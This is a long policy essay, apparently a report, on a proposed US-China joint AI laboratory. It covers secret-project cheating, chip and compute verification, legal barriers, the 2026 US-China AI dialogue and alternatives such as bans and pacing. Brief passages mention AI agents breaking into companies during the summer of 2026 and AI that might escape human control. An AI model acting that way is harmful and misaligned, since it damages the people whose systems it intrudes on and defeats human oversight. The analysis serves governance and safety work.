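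How far ahead a secret project could get depends on its size. If progress is proportional to compute and the two laboratories never duplicate each other's work, a secret project a tenth as big as OpenSeek adds about five weeks of progress in a year. To get six months ahead in a year, it needs half as much compute as OpenSeek, or less if it skips safety work. For example, if OpenSeek has a million chips and uses half of them for safety work, a secret project that does no safety work needs only 250,000 chips to get six months ahead in a year.

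Computing power equal to 250,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would be hard to hide in one place. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think satellites can find most undisguised data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s or more. They can't rule out disguised sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Beijing could spread its chips over 25 sites of 10,000 each, if scattered sites can train a model together efficiently. Each site would be harder to spot, but the United States would have 25 chances to find one.

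*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of it. If OpenSeek had a tenth of the world's compute, even 1.4% would add less than two months of progress in a year, or a little over three if OpenSeek spent half its compute on safety. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

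These calculations no longer hold if somebody discovers a much better way to train models. An American researcher at OpenSeek might discover one and tell only Washington. A small secret team could then get far ahead with few chips, and counting chips would not reveal its work.

### Found after three months or after ten

Suppose Beijing starts its project on 1 January 2028 and needs twelve months to pull ahead of OpenSeek. Once Washington has evidence, it needs two months to check the evidence and decide what to do. If it then starts its own project from the shared model, that also takes twelve months.

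| | Found after three months | Found after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's project starts | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| Washington finds evidence | 1 April 2028 | 1 November 2028 |
| Washington decides how to respond | 1 June 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Beijing pulls ahead of OpenSeek | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |
| Washington's project reaches the same point | 1 June 2029 | 1 January 2030 |
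| Beijing's lead | 5 months | 12 months |

If Beijing cheated, its lead would equal the time Washington took to notice plus the time it took to decide how to respond. If Washington noticed early, America would end up five months behind, which is close to how far Chinese companies trail American ones now.

Early discovery also gives Washington more choices. In June 2028 it still has seven months to demand an inspection, stop chip deliveries, or send Beijing's staff home from OpenSeek so that the secret project stops receiving OpenSeek's discoveries. Speeding up OpenSeek would be pointless while those staff are there. If discovery comes late, Washington has to decide on the day Beijing pulls ahead. Only fast measures, such as a cyberattack or a strike on the data centres, could then prevent a long Chinese lead, and the laboratory is supposed to prevent that kind of conflict.

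Washington could prepare by keeping staff, chips and plans ready, so that its own project would take six months instead of twelve. If it discovered Beijing's secret project early, it would finish on 1 December 2028, a month before Beijing. If it discovered the project late, it would still finish six months behind. But these preparations would look a lot like a secret project, and Beijing might respond by starting its own.

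Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint survives only if progress can't stay hidden for too long, and this applies here too. Quick decisions matter as much as quick detection, but research on verification covers them less. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, discuss only the steps up to detecting a violation.

### Finding the chips

Most plans for verification start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons: frontier AI needs huge amounts of compute, and large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A third is that very few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these factories could record every new chip and follow it to a data centre. Koopmanschap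 and Barten think this would work today, though they consider only the technology, not whether governments would agree.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips might still be unaccounted for after more tracing. Export controls give buyers a reason not to disclose their purchases. FDD (2026), an American think tank, reported in June that orders had surged from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese firms have subsidiaries. It said it was unclear how many chips had reached Chinese firms through a gap in the rules.

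Cooling equipment is the best sign of a data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about ten megawatts of heat and usually needs cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One image-recognition program detected every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

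Electricity records have a similar limit, because cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants also draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. Power readings are more useful at sites that a country has declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors check each chip's unique identifier, work out how much electricity the declared chips should use, and compare that with what the site actually uses. If the site uses much more, it may contain undeclared chips.

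### Seeing what the chips are doing

A joint laboratory is difficult to verify because inspectors can't learn what chips are doing just by knowing where they are. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, finds that countries can already verify agreements to pool resources, because partners in a shared institution can see how their contributions are used. It also finds that countries can't yet verify rules about what happens inside each other's data centres. OpenSeek needs both kinds of verification, since each partner also has to know that the other isn't training something better at home.

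Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make such rules verifiable. One of their methods works roughly like this:

1. Both countries inspect a data centre and attach recording devices, called network taps, to the cables between its chips.
2. The taps make short digital fingerprints of the data that passes through. A fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but altered data would no longer match it.
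3. The owner declares what the chips were doing.
4. Inspectors choose pieces of the declared work, and computers that both sides trust check them against the fingerprints and run them again.

If the rerun results don't match the declared ones, the declaration was false. Inspectors don't have to rerun much. If 1% of the declared pieces are false and inspectors rerun 300 at random, they have a 95% chance of including at least one false piece. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a similar system that could be installed quickly in existing data centres.

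Features built into the chips could give more precise answers. Some leading chips already offer *confidential computing*, which lets two parties check a calculation without seeing each other's private data. But China would have to trust features designed by Nvidia, and America would have to trust Huawei's. Nobody can examine an advanced chip's whole structure without destroying it. New features would also take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Harack and colleagues think countries could build and install devices outside the chips much sooner, perhaps after several months of focused work.

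In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more cautious. They expect that cheaters could get around both kinds of hardware until researchers make substantial progress, and they think methods that rely on people are closer to ready.

| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips missing from declared sites | Gaps in the records of older chips | Possible now, with access to factories and sites |
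| Inspecting data centres | Extra chips or altered equipment | Inspectors must know where to go | Possible now, if both governments agree |
| Monitoring power use | Undeclared chips at known sites | Small hidden sites look like other businesses | Possible now, with help from utilities |
| Recording devices outside the chips | False claims about what chips did | Unsolved technical and security problems | Small pilots |
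| Features inside the chips | Detailed evidence of what chips did | Each side must trust the other's chip designers | Some exist, new ones would take years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites, projects or ideas | Staff may be loyal, or afraid | Could start soon |
| Intelligence agencies | Any of these | Hard to share evidence without exposing sources | Possible without the other side's consent |

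In 2026 the hardware was still at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's pilot, which puts network taps on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, was testing equipment on racks in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tried to defeat it and published its failures as well as its successes. Both companies would benefit from more spending on verification, but they are candid about how much work remains. A rack holds far fewer chips than the thousands that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

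Money shouldn't be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan in *AI 2040*, say the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Amodo reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

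### Whether colleagues would notice

American and Chinese researchers at OpenSeek would work together every day, so they would notice if the other country's best people suddenly left or stopped sharing ideas about a promising subject. Ordinary arms control lacks this check. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Researchers in the same laboratory might notice such secrecy much sooner.

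But colleagues at OpenSeek would see only what happened there. A government could staff a secret project with people who had never worked at OpenSeek, and it might need only a few if AI does most of the research. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowing depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A Chinese researcher who exposed a state secret to Americans would risk a long prison sentence. American whistleblowers risk prison too, but they have a free press to talk to, so Beijing would probably learn of an American project more easily than Washington would learn of a Chinese one.

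Working together also makes cheating easier. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader wanted Chinese officials and researchers to be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know the most efficient methods and could secretly use them. OpenSeek has the same problem, because the people watching for cheating would also learn what they would need to know to cheat.

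Colleagues would be a useful check alongside other checks. If satellites, whistleblowers and spies each have a 10% chance per month of exposing a project, and they work independently, there is a 61% chance that at least one exposes it within three months and a 96% chance within ten. With only one of these methods, the chances are 27% and 65%. Real methods aren't fully independent, because a government that hides a project well on a military base may evade all three.

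### A company that gets ahead

Private companies could overtake OpenSeek without anyone breaking a promise. The US government could probably outspend any one of them if it made the project enough of a priority. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, NASA's budget at the peak of the Apollo programme was a share of the economy worth about $244 billion a year today. But a company with less money could still overtake OpenSeek by having a better idea.

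Beijing would hear about a better commercial model by the time it went on sale. But the company might use it internally for months first, and American officials might get early access. In that case Washington would have gained a lead, and Beijing couldn't tell whether this was deliberate. Beijing could accept second place, fund a Chinese rival, or ask Washington to get the model for OpenSeek.

The partners could agree in advance that each government must obtain any model its companies build that is better than the laboratory's own, and hand it over. Companies would demand a high price, and some might hide their best models to avoid the rule. But a company that wants customers for a model has to release it eventually, so it can't hide the model for as long as an army can.

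### Learning and leaving

A partner could also learn what it needs and leave. The other country would notice at once but couldn't take the knowledge back. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Harack and colleagues expect this kind of risk to remain the main limit on agreements to share knowledge, because the recipient can't easily show that it won't use the knowledge against the country that shared it.

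If both countries had copies of the same model, neither would gain an immediate lead by leaving OpenSeek. Compute would matter more after that. If America still had 16 times as much compute as China, it would probably pull ahead, so China would have more to fear from a break-up. But if the two countries had split their chips equally and China's half were in China, China would lose less by leaving, because it could take American know-how and enough hardware to use it.

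Delivering the chips in stages would help, since a country that left early would give up the later deliveries. A notice period would help less, because a government that planned to leave would build its secret project first and give notice when it was ready. The other side would have to detect the preparations, as in the timeline.

### A stolen copy

A third country could steal the model. Harris and Harris (2025) investigated security at American data centres and AI companies in *America's Superintelligence Project*. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they warned that attackers could steal models from today's best data centres or, with relatively cheap attacks, disable the centres for months.

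A thief who copied the model and had enough chips to run it would get nearly everything the partners had paid for. The partners might never find out, since nothing would be missing. If they did, they couldn't get the copy back, but they could limit the thief's access to chips and keep improving their own model, so that the stolen one gradually became outdated.

Theft by a third country wouldn't give either partner a lead over the other, unless the thief was a close ally of one of them. It could still destroy their trust in each other, since Washington might suspect that Beijing had let Russia in, and neither partner could easily prove its innocence. OpenSeek would also give spies more people to recruit than an ordinary laboratory, because its staff would come from two rival countries. Inspectors could fairly easily confirm that a site protects its chips from thieves, according to *Mechanisms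 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but might find it harder to confirm that it protects a model's parameters.

### Measuring the inference split

A country would gain little from small-scale cheating on the equal split of inference compute. If each country has ten million chips and one hides another 100,000, it can run 1% more copies of the model and finish in 99 days a job that takes the other country 100. To run twice as many copies, it would have to hide ten million chips. The same 100,000 chips might be far more useful for developing a better model in secret.

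Deciding what counts as an equal share is harder. Chips differ in speed, so the partners would need a common unit such as H100-equivalents. Better software can also run more copies of a model on the same chip. If Chinese engineers doubled that number and kept the method to themselves, China could run twice as many copies as the United States without hiding any chips, and a chip count would still show an equal split.

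Most AI chips can both train models and run them, and a country could switch its chips from one use to the other in a crisis. Suppose each country has ten million chips for running models, and OpenSeek trains its models on another five million in the United States. If the United States seized those five million, it would have 15 million chips to China's ten million. China would know immediately but could do little about it, so the partners would need to divide the training chips between the two countries as well.

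Inspectors could count chips and measure how much of their time goes to inference. But according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, totals like these are unlikely to be enough, so inspectors would probably also need to check samples of the work itself. If they found a moderate imbalance, the partners could correct it by giving the disadvantaged side more chips from a common reserve, but a secret model would be harder to remedy.

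### Missiles and models

David Sacks has good reason to complain that "we can't verify" Chinese promises about AI. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles and watch the other side destroy them. But a data centre can be used to develop medicines one week and a secret model the next, and it looks the same from outside. A trained model fits on a few drives, so inspectors who watch one copy being destroyed can't tell whether others remain.

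Harack and colleagues reply that digital verification isn't necessarily harder than physical verification. The internet already depends on computers using cryptography to check one another. Countries also had to develop ways of verifying missiles before they could agree on treaties like the one of 1987.

This is a good reply where inspectors have access to the computers, because cryptography can show that a declared data centre did what its owner says. It can't show that a government has no hidden data centres. To look for those, countries still depend on chip records, satellites and people, much as they did with missiles.

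Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become a bigger problem as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous AI. If that amount halved every year, a project that needed 250,000 chips in 2028 would need about 8,000 in 2033, few enough to escape detection by satellite. This is a serious difficulty for agreements that stop AI at a fixed level, such as the one drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025).

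Better algorithms should be less of a problem for a joint laboratory, because it would use them too. However efficient both became, a cheater would still need a large fraction of the laboratory's compute to get far ahead of it. This advantage disappears if AI at some fixed level of capability could win a war or escape human control even when the other side has slightly better AI.

The partners would have to trust their checks from the day they shared their first model, and in 2026 the best of the new hardware was in small pilots. Sun (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that verification problems and a lack of trust already complicate arms-control talks between the two countries. He would start with less sensitive subjects, such as assessing AI risks, whereas OpenSeek would start with each country's most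 valuable models.

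## Legal and political obstacles, and what the two governments have agreed

OpenAI and DeepSeek couldn't legally form OpenSeek today, even if their owners and staff all wanted to. American rules restrict the money, chips and some of the knowledge that would go into it, and Chinese rules restrict technology and data. Officials could waive many of these rules, but in 2026 the US government tightened the American ones, even as the two governments began to talk about AI's dangers.

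### American limits on money

The US Treasury's rule on outbound investment, in force since January 2025, comes closest to forbidding the laboratory. It bars Americans from knowingly entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner, anywhere in the world, to develop an AI system trained with more than 10^25 calculations, or 10^24 if the system is trained mainly on biological data. If OpenSeek had a million of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of full speed, it would pass the higher limit after about seven hours of training.

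The rule lets the Treasury secretary exempt a deal that serves the national interest. The current secretary, Scott Bessent, also leads the American side of the AI talks with China, so he could in principle both negotiate the laboratory and exempt it. But a president can no longer end the restrictions just by revoking an executive order, because Congress wrote them into law in December 2025 in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The US government has since proposed detailed rules under the act. China's commerce ministry says these rules would widen the restrictions, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

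The ministry also complained that the Treasury had imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. Treasury sanctions usually bar Americans from doing any business with the sanctioned company, so sanctions on OpenSeek's Chinese partner could end the partnership immediately.

Chinese investment in American AI companies would be subject to different rules. If a Chinese company took a large stake in OpenAI, a US government committee would review the deal for threats to national security, and the president could block it.

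### Chips, knowledge and weapons

The Commerce Department decides which chips can go to China, so OpenSeek would need the department's licences to send China its half of the inference chips. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip that Chinese customers could buy under licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On 16 November the department tightened its limits again, including on chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

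Export rules also cover information shared within the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California who isn't a permanent resident, that legally counts as an export to China. An OpenSeek engineer from Hangzhou might need a licence to see the details of a chip design on a colleague's screen. Published research is exempt, though, and much of what AI researchers know isn't on the control list.

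In January 2025 Biden's officials issued a rule that required licences for exporting the parameters of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. In May Trump's officials said they wouldn't enforce it. After that, a company still needed a licence to send China the best chips for training a model, but might not have needed one to send the trained model.

Military versions would be harder to share. After the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, Congress suspended licences for exporting weapons to China, and American arms rules also cover technical data and help with using weapons. American staff at OpenSeek would probably break those rules if they helped tune a model for the Chinese navy. The president can lift the suspension by reporting to Congress that doing so serves the national interest, but no president has yet lifted it completely.

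### What happened to cooperation in space

The Wolf Amendment shows how Congress can block a partnership by restricting an agency's spending. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, added a clause to a spending bill that stopped NASA from using its money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China". Congress kept renewing the clause in later spending bills, long after Wolf retired.

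The clause also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which works on AI. In 2011 that office spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials, and Congress's auditors found that it had broken the law. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress can't use spending limits to stop the president from conducting diplomacy. The clause doesn't cover the Treasury, which leads the current AI talks.

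Later versions allow exceptions if the agency certifies to Congress that the work won't pass sensitive technology to China. In 2023 NASA used this exception to let researchers it funded apply to study moon rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back. Work on a frontier AI model would be much harder to certify, because the model is itself sensitive technology.

Congress could stop OpenSeek without passing a law like the Wolf Amendment, by refusing to fund America's half. The laboratory might need more than $50 billion a year from each government.

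### Chinese limits on technology, data and travel

China lets companies export some technologies freely, requires a licence for others and bans the export of the rest. If a technology needs a licence, a company must get the commerce authorities' permission before it starts serious negotiations. In August 2020, when Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, Beijing added content-recommendation algorithms and several technologies for talking to AI systems to the list of technologies that need a licence. DeepSeek might therefore need permission before it could discuss a merger in any detail. If the current list didn't cover its training methods, the ministries in charge could add them.

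TikTok is also the best evidence that leaders can get round such rules. In January 2026, with both governments' agreement, a new joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the app's American business. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, kept just under a fifth of the venture and licensed the algorithm to it. But the deal took more than five years, even though it concerned a short-video app and was meant to reduce Chinese influence. OpenSeek would give China an equal share of something far more sensitive.

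China's data rules would matter if OpenSeek trained its base model in the United States. Companies need a security assessment from the Cyberspace Administration of China before sending abroad what officials classify as "important data", or personal information about more than a million people. This requirement would probably complicate the transfer of years of conversations between DeepSeek and its users, though public web pages would cause little trouble. Since April 2025, a similar US Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China. It also covers jobs that would give people living there access to the data.

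Limits on travel are harder to establish because the Chinese government doesn't seem to have published any order aimed at AI researchers. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities apparently feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the US government might detain them to gain leverage in negotiations. Soon afterwards The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand in their passports. If these reports are right, the Chinese government would have to relax its limits before its best researchers could work alongside Americans in the United States.

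Some American and Chinese rules conflict. On 30 November 2026 three US agencies warned American companies that new Chinese regulations could expose them to asset seizures if they obeyed American sanctions or export controls. The warning also mentioned limits on some managers and employees entering or leaving China, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the regulations were defensive and didn't target any country. OpenSeek would be easy to penalise under both sets of rules. If Washington refused it a licence to supply chips to its Chinese staff, it could lose property in China for complying or face prosecution in America for supplying them anyway.

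### Who could change the rules

| Rule | What it would stop | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on outbound investment | A joint venture that trains frontier models | The Treasury for a single deal, Congress for the statute |
| US chip controls | Sending the best chips to China | The Commerce Department, on the president's orders |
| US suspension of arms exports | Helping China build military versions | The president, after reporting to Congress |
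| Wolf Amendment | Joint work by NASA or the White House science office | Congress, or the agency by certifying an exception |
| Chinese technology-export list | DeepSeek passing on its methods | China's commerce and science ministries |
| Chinese data-export rules | Sending important data to America | The Cyberspace Administration |
| Reported travel limits | Chinese researchers moving to America | China's leadership |

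An American president who wanted the laboratory could remove most of these obstacles without a vote in Congress, though Congress would have to approve the funding. His successor could then cancel the licences on the first day in office. Only a statute or a treaty would be harder to undo, and a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Xi Jinping could change the Chinese rules more easily, but he could reverse the changes just as easily, so Washington would have less reason to trust his promise to keep them.

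### What officials and their advisers want

Advisers in both countries want the talks to exclude what OpenSeek would share. In September 2026 Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to China's security ministry, wrote that the two countries need not share model parameters or core technologies. Two months earlier, MacCarthy and Schonander had advised Washington in their Brookings article to keep access to American models out of the talks. These advisers wanted to make talks possible by assuring their own governments that nothing valuable would be put at risk. They were not rejecting Goldstein and Salib's proposal, which they may never have read.

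*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a different reason to talk. Former American officials argued in July that discussions about AI safety would help Washington learn about China's advances and weak points. That may be a good argument for a meeting, but Beijing will be slow to let Americans into its laboratories if it thinks they have come to collect intelligence.

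Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. According to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, President Trump suggested at a press conference on 20 November that selling advanced chips abroad had been "destructive" and had helped other countries catch up. He also said he would forbid American companies to build data centres outside the United States, though he hadn't yet discussed this with his advisers. Such a ban could rule out a joint laboratory in a neutral country such as Singapore.

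Beijing no longer seems very eager for what Washington would contribute. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200. According to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China. Beijing still calls US export controls "economic coercion", so it may want them lifted without wanting to depend on American chips again.

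Public opinion looks like a smaller obstacle, at least in America. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI down. Only 9% preferred speed. The same year, 53% told the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that the United States should pursue friendly cooperation with China, up from 40% in 2024. But people can want safety and better relations without wanting to give China half of the country's AI chips, and pollsters don't seem to have asked about a joint laboratory. Opponents could easily attack the proposal, and few politicians would want to defend it.

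### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. Afterwards, the American government said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides announced no agreement and no date for another meeting.

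In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Beijing's account contained almost the same words. Neither country gave up much, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision, and the statement included no inspections. But it showed that the two governments could agree on a statement about AI and weapons and both publish it.

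### The dialogue of September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to restart AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, chaired the first round in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry described the round as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including the talks in trade consultations may help keep AI on the agenda, because trade officials have to meet anyway. It could also let either government withhold cooperation on AI safety to gain leverage in a tariff dispute.

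The two governments then announced the same agreement in slightly different language:

| | White House | China's official news agency |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
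| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American wording from a White House fact sheet, and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two accounts match closely apart from the name. Neither mentions a slower pace of development, limits on models, or inspections.

The incident channel is the most practical part. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government. In a quick call, US officials could explain that it was an accident and tell Chinese engineers how to stop it, which might prevent the kind of mistaken war that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. But this would only work if the US officials knew whose agents they were and Beijing believed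 the explanation. As Stan points out, the fact sheet doesn't define an incident, so officials might also disagree about when to call.

The governments disagree more about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". By contrast, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue a pathway towards AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A laboratory run by the two countries wouldn't need the UN, but it would involve much more shared control than Kratsios seems willing to accept.

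### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Earlier he had suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the danger of terrorists or other groups using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Both governments would want to prevent such things even if they were determined to race.

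In the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Common duties would go further than exchanging methods, because they would bind companies in both countries.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper article, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. By early December neither government seemed to have published an account of the meeting or confirmed that it took place. Officials may have met quietly or postponed it, so the dialogue hasn't necessarily failed, but the public evidence for progress is still mostly from September.

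Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xi's version was vaguer. He told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account didn't mention specific limits on military systems. It isn't clear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

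This looks broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less certain. The two governments published nearly the same sentence in 2024, but in 2026 only the American account includes the military limit. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said that he and Xi would create some joint safety mechanisms, but he did not say what they were.

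### How far this is from a joint laboratory

OpenSeek would need the two countries to share models, researchers, money and chips. So far they have agreed to share views and, in an emergency, warnings. They may soon share testing methods, which could do some good, because everyone is safer if a Chinese laboratory learns to find a dangerous flaw. But testers can exchange methods without seeing each other's models. The two countries moved further apart on chips in the same month that their presidents promised to keep AI under human control. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two presidents holding hands and briefly hugging while disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

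Like Goldstein and Salib, most supporters of deeper cooperation hope that leaders will come to see the danger differently. A serious accident might change leaders' minds faster than any argument. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened American and Soviet leaders enough that they agreed to a hotline in June 1963 and a partial ban on nuclear tests that August.

But they also kept building missiles for years and never built any together. The events of 2026 look similar on a smaller scale. AI agents attacked real companies in the summer, the US and China agreed on their own hotline in September, and the US tightened its chip controls in November. A worse accident could bring more cooperation, but it could also convince each government that it must control the technology by itself, especially if each blamed the other.

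Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. They could use the meeting to agree on what counts as an AI incident, or to let the two governments' testers work together. If they wanted to go further, Bessent could exempt a small joint safety project from the investment rules, and Beijing could let a few of its leading researchers travel to work on it.

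## Other ways to end or slow the race

Goldstein and Salib argue for a joint laboratory by ruling out racing, disarmament and promises to share models, so their case is weaker if they overlooked a better option. Other proposals include banning superintelligence, slowing AI down, threatening to sabotage any country that gets too far ahead, sharing only safety research, and building a laboratory that belongs to many countries.

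### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* announced a statement against developing superintelligence. The signatories want a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. One signatory said in Asia Times that they wanted a worldwide ban, not a temporary pause like the one campaigners called for in 2023.

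The ban has conditions instead of an end date, so it could last two years or forever. The statement doesn't say how countries would enforce the ban, who would decide that scientists agree, or how anyone would measure public support in China, which has no free press or national elections.

The more detailed draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the main limit in the American rule on joint ventures. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep it at a monitored site. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, so a single hidden cluster of that size wouldn't be much of a threat. The chip limit is so low because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs. But satellites can reliably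 find only data centres hundreds of times larger, so inspectors would depend heavily on chip records and informants.

A single country could also ban superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban, together with a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, but the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the bill's summary defines superintelligence to include AI that only matches people across a wide range of tasks. Most people would call that AGI, so the ban would cover less capable AI than its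 name suggests.

The bill would require the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence. But the US would pause without waiting for those agreements. If China carried on, it would probably catch up within a year, an outcome Sacks and Amodei both want to avoid.

### Slowing down by agreement

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives signed it too. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, in case the world ever needs them. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination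 to pace automated research* points out. Having these tools would not in itself slow AI down, so even people who want to win the race could sign.

The employees went to the government because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying that "we may have to pace" AI so society has time to protect itself against new capabilities. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further than the employees and told the companies to start coordinating now.

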